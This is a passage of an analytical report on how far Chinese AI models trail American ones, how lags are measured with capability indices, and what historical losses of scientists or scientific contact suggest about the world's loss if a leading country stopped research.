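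The result may not carry over to AI. A mathematician gains mainly from good colleagues and time to think, while an AI researcher also needs a lot of compute. American laboratories have most of it, so location could matter more in AI. But their staff in London or Toronto can use the same chips, so an engineer who is refused an American visa may lose less by working from another office. The medallists also started their careers decades ago, when Chinese students had far fewer good options at home.

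### Researchers who move and researchers who leave science

When researchers leave a country, the world can lose much less than that country does, because they may continue their work elsewhere. Suppose that 100 leave the United States after a change in visa rules. Sixty find jobs abroad where they get as much done, 25 find jobs where they get half as much done, and 15 give up research. The world's loss is then equivalent to 27.5 researchers, compared with 100 for the United States.

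Thirteen of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample left the United States, but all 13 went to companies or universities elsewhere, so the loss to the world was smaller than the loss to the United States. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and American start-ups now build products on them. Aidan Gomez and Llion Jones, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, also helped found companies outside the United States, Gomez in Toronto and Jones in Tokyo.

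Such departures can help the rest of the world by spreading skills that had been confined to a few laboratories. They can also do harm by breaking up a team whose members did better work together than apart. Past expulsions and immigration quotas are better evidence of these effects than the trackers, which record where individuals went but not what happened to the colleagues they left behind.

The trackers are worst at detecting people who never become researchers. If a student can't get a visa and takes a job in banking, no conference paper or affiliation record shows the loss to AI research. How often this happens depends on the opportunities students have at home. Someone turned away from Stanford can now study at Tsinghua, the university with the most authors at NeurIPS in 2025, and DeepSeek's staff show how successful a career in China can be. A student in a country with no strong AI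 laboratory has no such alternative, so the world would lose more if that student were kept out of the United States, even though far fewer current AI researchers come from such countries.

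## How far other countries trail the leading models

Capability lags are a more direct measure than researcher numbers of how long a country's developers would need to match the leaders. China has the closest followers, and from 2023 to 2025 its best models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. Most estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months. It is much less clear how fast Chinese developers would advance if they had nobody to follow.

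### Turning test scores into months

To calculate a lag, analysts need to place models from different years on one scale. A single benchmark stops separating the best models once they all answer nearly everything correctly, so Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, sets out how it works. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

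score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model ten points below it 27%. The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are unknown, so a computer searches for the values that together best predict all the observed scores. Results from models tested on both old and new benchmarks place the two on a common scale.

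Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, 150, with no maximum score. It warns that a specialised model can score low even if it is excellent in its own field.

The lag is the time since the leading country first reached the follower's score. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 from early test results. That score is slightly above an OpenAI model's from early February and below another's from early March, so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models, which smooths out the jumps between releases, gives a lag of 6.1 months.

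These estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. The 90% range for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. If the frontier rises by about 15 points a year, that range alone equals three and a half months of progress.

### The lag from 2023 to late 2026

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

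Some of those frontier models can be counted as partly British. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model at the end of 2025.

Other countries are further back. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.9. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level about eight months earlier. China's DeepSeek-R1, released three months before Mistral Medium 3, scored 139.3.

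China's lag seems to have shortened in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the leading closed models are American. The gap averaged eight points, which would be more than six months of progress at the usual rate. The two figures can differ because the leading models improve in jumps, so a follower may be many points behind a model released only recently.

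Estimates for Kimi K3 were similar. *On Kimi K3*, a post by thezvi, puts the model at least four months behind the leading models, and probably six. It also places the model's unofficial ECI exactly on the Chinese trend line, which suggests that K3 was a normal step forward for China rather than a sudden leap.

American developers then pulled ahead again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, five points above the previous record. American models had reached Kimi K3's level in February or March, so China would have trailed by eight or nine months that day if Kimi K3 had still been its best model. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, out by late November, probably narrowed the gap.

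Reports from the end of the year disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but it applies an Epoch AI estimate for cybersecurity to all abilities. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model after only 93 days. That claim covers one American model on one index, and matching some American model is easier than matching the best one.

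### Why the measures disagree

Different tests can give very different lags for the same model. At least three organisations compared GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older American models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's skill at cyberattacks. AISI used 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, a testing centre within the American government, assessed the model's overall ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, used dozens of benchmarks.

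| Measure | American model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | A model from February 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 7 months |

AISI's overall range for the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the seven-month figure because it comes from fewer tests. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, using a version of the ECI built from cyber benchmarks. This could mean that the gap widened again or that the two sets of tests measure different skills.

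The gap tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 to Claude Opus 4.8's 85 on command-line tasks, but 13 to 26 on long programming projects. Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it ranks first of all models at building web pages, as judged by people, but solves only about 39% of the hardest problems on a mathematics benchmark where some American models solve close to 90%. An index that weights programming heavily will therefore show a shorter lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

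The measured gap also depends on the age of the benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each reflects the time when it was made. If both countries' models have nearly mastered an old benchmark, the gap between their scores has to be small.

Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. American laboratories do this too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they trail on. But a laboratory that trails on most benchmarks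 has more reason to buy such data, which would make its lag look shorter than it is.

Some well-known figures compare models' scores at one point in time instead of measuring a lag. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). The figure compares ratings from March 2026, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. The percentage can mislead because, as with chess ratings, only the difference in points between two models has a meaning. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave that preference unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%.

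People also can't reward ability they don't notice. If two models both write a good email, a user may prefer the friendlier one, even if only the other could prove a difficult theorem.

A percentage gap on a test with a maximum score can mislead in a similar way. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the gap on the LiveBench benchmark had fallen from 9% in May to 3% after a September release. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, which means DeepSeek's made 14% more mistakes. Neither the 3% nor the 14% figure shows how many months DeepSeek would need to close the gap.

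The date of a comparison can change the result by months. A lag is shortest on the day a follower releases a model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), although the model hadn't become worse. Journalists tend to write about the gap just after a Chinese model comes out, so they often quote the lower figures.

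All these measures depend on models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

The ECI and the tests with secret questions deserve the most weight as measures of general ability. They suggest that China's best models were at least six months behind the leading models in mid-2026, and quite possibly eight months or more.

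### What followers get from the leaders

A country seven months behind could be making progress independently or depending on the leader for every advance. The history of the lag gives one clue. Epoch AI finds that the frontier began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models that reason at length. If the frontier went from rising eight points a year to 15 and Chinese developers had kept improving at the old rate, they would have fallen another 12 points behind by the end of 2025, adding more than nine months to their lag. Instead, their models also began to improve faster.

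Chinese developers therefore weren't advancing at a fixed pace of their own. They may have sped up by learning from American models, or the same cheaper hardware and shared ideas may have helped both countries. Telling these explanations apart requires looking beyond the lag to what passes from one country to the other.

*Published methods* are the oldest way for followers to catch up, and their effect is the hardest to measure because everyone uses them. Even an unpublished method can help followers, as with DeepSeek's reasoning model, because they learn that the approach works and can stop using compute on alternatives. scaling01 lists this among the reasons catching up is easier than leading.

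*Distillation* means training one model on the output of another. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers and, if visible, the reasoning steps behind them. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot in particular. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation.

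Distillation probably happened, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped. thezvi thinks it clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but is clearly far from the whole explanation, and suspects that much of it came from Claude Fable 5. There was little time for that. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and during that period switched it off for everyone after the American government barred foreigners from using it. Moonshot might have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly in the months before. It could have used older Claude models for longer.

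scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress and found that Chinese laboratories had been gaining faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. This is weak evidence, as scaling01 admits. Followers may gain faster simply because catching up is easier, and the comparison included the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, which might have been lucky.

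*Hired staff* seem to be a smaller channel. The follow-up of Chinese researchers in the United States found that only 10% had moved to China in six years. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and offer researchers less compute for their experiments. However, counting people can understate this channel, since one person can take an unpublished method to a new employer. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, is among those who have returned from the United States.

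China's dependence on other countries is clearest in its use of imported chips. Smugglers bring some in, and Chinese companies also rent American-designed chips in other Asian countries. Domestic production is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. One of Huawei's large data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

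Chinese laboratories also develop their own methods. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has two new design features that help information persist through the network's layers. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot says these features help make the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute and data into ability. American companies may have found similar improvements and kept them secret. But Moonshot couldn't have copied the design from a rival's answers, because distillation transfers a model's behavior, not the way its layers are connected.

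Kimi K3 is also among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Researchers need this code for their experiments, so a Chinese laboratory could use its own model to speed up its work without American help.

Chinese developers can design and train strong models themselves, so they could continue without American researchers. They would probably progress more slowly, because they would lose a source of training data and an indication of which approaches work. They would struggle much more if they also lost access to foreign chips.

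### Chip export controls as a test

In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls look like a natural experiment, because they affected Chinese developers but not American ones. If Chinese progress depended on American technology, China's lag behind the United States should have grown.

The lag didn't grow in any lasting way for more than three years. It reached 14 months at one point after the controls began, later fell to four, and was roughly four to six months in the summer of 2026. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence takes the recent gains as a sign that Chinese companies are finding ways around the restrictions.

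But these figures can't show that the controls failed. Epoch AI's lag figures start in 2023, after the controls took effect, so there is no earlier lag on the same scale for comparison. The restriction was also incomplete. Chips last for years, so companies could keep using those they had bought before October 2022, and any stockpile would have delayed the effect. Others got new chips from smugglers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

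Better methods could also have hidden the damage from the chip controls. If a company has half the chips it wanted but learns to train the same model with half the compute, its results don't change. Scarcity may have pushed Chinese engineers to find such savings sooner. Without the controls, they might have found fewer savings but had far more chips, and they could have trailed by two months or not at all.

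A good test of how chip export controls affected China would need a second China that faced none, and the nearest substitutes are poor. French companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, yet the leading French developer was behind DeepSeek in 2025. Access to chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier, but the comparison doesn't show what Chinese companies, which have more researchers and a larger home market, would have done with the same access.

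Events in late 2026 are better evidence that chips matter. The American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, which left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare capacity. Z.ai reportedly had to postpone new models because it had less access to advanced chips. The effect came soon after the change, and the spare capacity suggests that Chinese demand had been real.

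The rental rules were not the only possible cause of the widening gap that autumn. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and its Fable 5.2 was an unusually large step forward.

The controls may also have a larger effect in future, so the fairly steady lag of the past four years is not a reliable guide to the next four. An old stockpile becomes less useful as frontier models need more compute, and Epoch AI expects the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output to widen.

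### How long the frontier would stand still

A lag can be used to roughly estimate how much progress the world would lose if the leader stopped. If the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year and the follower is seven months behind, the follower has to gain about nine points (15 × 7/12 = 8.75) to match the leader's last model, and the frontier would not advance until it did.

If the follower is independent and keeps improving at 15 points a year, this takes seven months. If it depended on the leader for half of its speed, it improves at 7.5 points a year and needs 14 months. In general, the standstill is the lag divided by the follower's remaining speed, as a share of the frontier's old speed:

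| Lag when the leader stops | Follower at full speed | At half speed | At a quarter of its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

The follower's speed without a leader matters more than the exact lag because it is less certain. The best measures of the lag differ by a factor of about two, while the follower's speed could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of its old rate to the full rate.

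The follower's speed also determines whether the delay stays fixed or keeps growing. If the follower advances as fast as the leader did, the delay stays at seven months. If it advances half as fast, the delay would reach 25 months three years after the leader stopped.

A follower might not slow down straight away, though. Chinese developers could keep learning from the leader's published papers, and from its last models if the company kept them running, until they caught up. They would have to make new advances on their own only after that. The standstill could therefore be close to seven months even if progress afterwards were much slower. Closing the American models to foreign users would immediately remove some of that help.

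Access to chips could change the result in either direction. If American laboratories stopped training and foreign companies could buy or rent their hardware, Chinese developers might speed up. But if the law that stopped the laboratories also banned chip exports to every country, the follower's speed could fall well below half.

Seven months also understates the gap in November 2026, because Fable 5.2 had raised the frontier well above its trend. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models improve by 13.8 points a year. If Moonshot had improved at that rate since Kimi K3, it would have scored about 160 points when Fable 5.2 came out with 174. It would then need about another year to match that score, or two years at half the rate. This estimate mixes an unofficial score with an official one, so it could be wrong by several months.

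These calculations assume that every leading American developer stops. If only one did, the best models would keep improving with little delay, because several developers are close together. The same is true of Britain's contribution through Google DeepMind. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's new Gemini 4 Argon at 166, a few points behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which tied for first place. If Google DeepMind had closed that month, the world's best model would have been the same, but the field would later have missed whatever its researchers would have discovered next.

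## What happened when countries lost scientists or scientific contact

Natural experiments such as wars, purges and border closures can show what a field misses when its researchers never make their next discoveries, which the lag between two countries' models can't. Economists have studied several of them. The fields and departments that lost people or contact usually did worse afterwards, sometimes by a third or more. Most of the studies can't show whether the world as a whole produced less science. Only one such event, the British funding cut of the 1970s, took place in AI itself.

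### Two camps of scientists after 1914

The First World War split Western science into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how long deliveries were delayed. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard in about 26 days. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

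The share of scientists' citations that went to new work from the other camp also fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Scientists more likely hadn't seen the newer papers than left them out for political reasons, because citations to enemy research from before the war didn't fall in the same way.

To test whether this made scientists less productive, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on foreign research to different degrees. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to the most influential research were to work from what became the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups lived through the war in the same country, so if contact mattered, the biochemists should have fallen behind. The estimates imply that they did, publishing about 33% fewer papers a year after 1914, compared with the biologists. Italian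 physicists had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, and their estimated drop was 55%, compared with scientists who had relied only on research from home.

Scientists who lost contact also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. So losing access to a small number of top foreign papers could do a country a good deal of harm.

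The war disrupted research in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tried to rule these out as explanations. The result held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they compared fields only within the same camp and year. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign work hadn't died at a higher rate. But scientists who had relied on research from allied countries also seem to have published less. Their decline was about half as large, and the estimates for the top 1% are too imprecise to tell the two declines apart. Part of the effect could therefore come from something that hurt all fields with strong foreign ties.

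A more basic limit is that the study compares groups of scientists with one another. These invented figures show why that says little about total output:

| Papers per year | Biochemists | Biologists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After, if both fields shrink | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| After, if biology grows while biochemistry shrinks | 80 | 120 | 200 |

In both of the later cases, biochemists publish a third fewer papers than biologists, but total output falls by 38% in one and doesn't change in the other. Scientists' average output did fall during the war and the boycott, but scientists also lost students, money and time during the war, so nobody can say how much of the general decline came from the loss of contact.

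### The German dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. Within two years, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. These 41 made up 18% of the professors but accounted for 47% of output when papers are weighted by later citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

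Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used this difference to study 690 people who took mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' later success at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that didn't. A drop in faculty quality of one standard deviation, a measure of how much quality typically varies, had these effects:

| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of the drop |
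|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points lower |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points lower |
| Citations over a lifetime | 11.2 | 6.3 fewer |

The figures for professorships are the least informative about science as a whole. Universities have a limited number of chairs, so when a student from Göttingen missed out, a student from Munich may have got the job. The loss of citations is better evidence that research suffered. But students then often changed universities, and if the ablest left the damaged departments for intact ones, comparing the two groups of departments exaggerates the harm to the average student.

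Established scientists coped much better than doctoral students. In *Peer Effects in Science*, an early draft, Waldinger (2008) found no sign that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts became less productive when their departments lost colleagues, even those in the same specialism. In the published version (2011), he again found no effect on local colleagues, however good the departed scientists had been. This is probably because doctoral students need a supervisor to teach them skills and steer them to a good problem, while experienced researchers already have both.

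By contrast, Waldinger estimated in the draft that losing one average co-author cut a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The effect appeared only when the two had written together in the previous four years. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions this result, so it would deserve little weight on its own, but later studies of other events found similar effects.

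Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, compares patents by American inventors in the émigré chemists' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields after they arrived.

Moser and colleagues also looked at the fields that dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career, because the émigrés might later have chosen fields that were about to boom. They still found a substantial increase. It came mostly from new researchers who entered these fields, and established inventors didn't become more productive. Some of the newcomers may have given up work in other fields to follow the émigrés. If so, 31% overstates the net gain for American invention. Calculating the world's gain would also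 require subtracting what Germany lost.

### The arrival of Soviet mathematicians

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand mathematicians left, and about a third of them settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studied how this influx affected American mathematicians. Soviet mathematicians had concentrated on some fields, such as differential equations, and largely neglected others, so the study could compare Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' to those whose work didn't.

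The Americans with more overlap published less after 1992 and wrote fewer highly cited papers. More of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the decline in output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they had greatly increased the total.

This is very different from the 31% rise in chemistry patents. The most plausible explanation is that mathematicians were competing for a fairly fixed number of university posts and journal pages, so a Soviet mathematician who got a post often took one that would have gone to an American. Counting papers can also understate progress, because if journals print about the same number each year, the count can't rise much even if the papers get better.

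Soviet ideas also became easier to obtain. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) compared areas of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong with areas where they had been weak. In the strong areas, Western mathematicians cited more Soviet work, specialised more narrowly and wrote in larger teams. Agrawal and colleagues think the sudden supply of results gave each mathematician more to master, so they needed collaborators who knew other parts of the subject. The study measures how mathematicians worked, and larger teams don't necessarily produce more or better mathematics.

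The Soviet case also shows that researchers with limited access to Western work can produce leading research. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, published a theorem that became the basis for studying which problems are inherently hard for computers. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, independently published essentially the same result in 1973. But the Soviet Union had a large and excellent mathematical community, and mathematicians need little equipment. A small country, or a field with costly experiments, might not have done so well alone.

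In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran (2015) then studied the mathematicians who stayed behind. Losing a high-quality collaborator hurt them, but losing people who worked on the same topics did not, and may even have helped by reducing competition. This fits Waldinger's findings on Germany. In both countries, researchers suffered when they lost direct collaborators, and much less when they lost other scientists nearby.

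### The American quotas of the 1920s

In 1921 and 1924 the United States set immigration quotas by nationality. Congress mainly wanted to keep out poor workers from eastern and southern Europe, but the quotas applied to scientists too. Moser and San (2020), in *Immigration, Science, and Invention*, used biographies of about 90,000 American scientists to estimate that by the 1950s the country was missing nearly 1,200 scientists who would otherwise have come.

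They then compared patents in the fields where eastern and southern Europeans had been active before the quotas with patents in the fields of other American scientists. Invention in the immigrants' fields fell by about two thirds relative to the others. Fewer scientists worked in these fields, and those who did patented less. Invention also fell by about half at companies that had employed such immigrants before the quotas, and the decline lasted into the 1960s.

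These are very large effects for a shortfall equal to little more than 1% of the scientists in the sample. Some of the missing people may have been exceptional, or their absence may have discouraged others from entering their fields. But the immigrants' fields could also have declined for other reasons, such as the Depression hitting some industries harder than others. And if inventors who would have joined these fields went into others instead, the comparison counts the move as both a loss to these fields and a gain to the others, so the gap overstates the national loss.

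The missing scientists might have struggled to find positions as good as those in the United States. Many would have spent the following decades in countries with poorer universities, and the Nazis later murdered Jewish scientists across the region. As a result, some of their research was lost to everyone.

### Tension between the United States and China since 2018

The evidence from the past decade concerns a partial loss of contact. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, separately investigated scientists with such ties.

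*The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with others whose foreign colleagues were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the scientists with Chinese ties became less productive relative to the others. The decline was clearer in citations than in the number of papers, but researchers in China may have cited their former partners less once they stopped working together, even if the work was as good as before. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, since China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries.

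*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers both the United States and China. Between 2016 and 2019, graduate students of Chinese ethnicity became 16% less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did were 4% less likely to stay. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Scientists of Chinese ethnicity who were already in the United States became 2–6% less productive than comparable colleagues. Researchers in China began to cite American work less, but this had no detectable effect on their average output.

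That average may hide losses among the best researchers. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Aghion and colleagues studied researchers in China who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative. The quality of their publications fell compared with that of other Chinese researchers, especially among the most productive and those in fields that Americans dominated. Both studies could be right if most researchers in China didn't need American partners but some of those closest to the frontier did.

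All these effects are much smaller than the ones after 1914. Researchers on both sides could still read each other's papers on the day they appeared, and most kept their jobs. The studies also cover only a few years, which is too short to measure the effect of students choosing another country and never joining an American laboratory.

### The Lighthill report and British AI

Britain cut back on AI research in the 1970s. Early in the decade, the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics and had never worked in AI. The council published his report in 1973.

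Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of using computers to automate practical tasks and to study the brain. He was much less impressed by work meant to connect the two, especially building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A robot with ten possible actions at each step has 1,000 possible three-step plans but 100 billion billion 20-step plans. A program that searches through plans can therefore succeed on a toy problem and fail completely on a real one.

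Donald Michie, who led the work on the Freddy robot in Edinburgh, defended the field in a televised debate. So did John McCarthy of Stanford, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop. McCarthy replied that AI had its own subject, the study of how to solve problems intelligently, whether or not it helped engineers or biologists. Lighthill's objection to blind search was sound, but later researchers found ways to avoid such search, partly by having programs learn which options were worth considering.

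The council cut its support, and work on Freddy ended. AI research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Large-scale funding returned about ten years later, in 1983, when Britain began the Alvey Programme in response to a Japanese computing project. The programme was a joint effort by government and industry worth about £350 million.

Some of the Edinburgh researchers stayed in Britain. Christopher Longuet-Higgins went to Sussex, and Robert Kowalski, whose ideas had helped to produce Prolog, went to Imperial College London. Harry Barrow, who had worked on Freddy, left for SRI International, a research institute in California. Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh at the time. He later struggled to find academic work in Britain and went to San Diego, where he joined the researchers around David Rumelhart, who later co-wrote the well-known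 backpropagation paper with him.

It isn't clear how many of these moves the report caused. But Hinton's career shows that the number of scientists a country loses can be a poor measure of the world's loss. Britain lost one of the most influential people in the history of the field, though the field may have gained from his meeting Rumelhart.

AI research slowed elsewhere in the mid-1970s, but probably not because of the British cut. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency reduced its support because Congress had told the department to pay only for research with a military purpose, and because officials were disappointed with projects on speech recognition. American researchers still produced important work in these years, including MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for infections. In Japan, Fukushima built the Neocognitron.

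British ideas also survived the funding cuts. David Warren wrote a fast version of Prolog, a logic programming language, in Edinburgh in 1977, and the Japanese computing project of the 1980s was based on logic programming. Robotics was the work most likely to have suffered, because it needed expensive equipment and a stable team. Nobody can know whether another ten years of work on Freddy would have led to useful robots sooner.

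The case is a poor natural experiment because it has no comparison group and the cut wasn't really an outside event. Agar (2020), in *What is Science For?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill's inquiry from the beginning. Officials already had doubts about the field, and the leading researchers in Edinburgh were quarrelling with one another. British AI might have declined somewhat even without the report. The episode shows that AI could continue after one of its main countries cut back, but Britain was much smaller than the United States, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the United States did the same.

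### From a country's loss to the world's loss

The dismissed German mathematicians had produced 47% of their country's citation-weighted output. How much of that work continued abroad is unknown, but if three quarters did, the world's direct loss was about 12% of German output. Waldinger reports that most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated, and that nearly all of those who stayed died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

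A scientist's early death is a better test of what the world loses, because the scientist can't continue the work in another country. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied life scientists whose eminent co-authors had died unexpectedly. The survivors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% relative to that of similar scientists who hadn't lost a co-author, and it didn't recover. The decline didn't depend on whether the co-authors had worked in the same place.

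In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied whole fields of research, not only the people who had worked with a scientist who died. After an eminent scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were especially likely to become highly cited. Some people had apparently stayed out of the field while its leader was alive, so the death set the field back less than the leader's own record would suggest.

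This is the most direct evidence against the second step of the two-country argument, the claim that nobody else would have done the same work soon afterwards. But it comes from cases where a field lost one scientist at a time. The outsiders had laboratories, grants and students, many of them in the United States. If a whole country stopped doing research, the field would lose its leading scientists there and many of their possible successors at the same time.

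When scientists migrate, one country gains the people another loses, as when a mathematician left Göttingen for New York, but broken contact can leave both sides worse off. When German journals stopped reaching Harvard, no other library benefited, and German scientists also lost access to American work. A rule that stops researchers from sharing results could therefore do more harm to the world than a rule that makes them work elsewhere, even if the second rule does more harm to the country that adopts it.

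Separation might have one advantage. After 1914, the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, which suggests that scientists were pursuing different questions. Iaria and colleagues point out that this needn't be bad for progress. Two groups that can't read each other's work will duplicate some discoveries, but they are also less likely to overlook the same ideas, as the American researchers who missed backpropagation did.

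### Applying these findings to AI

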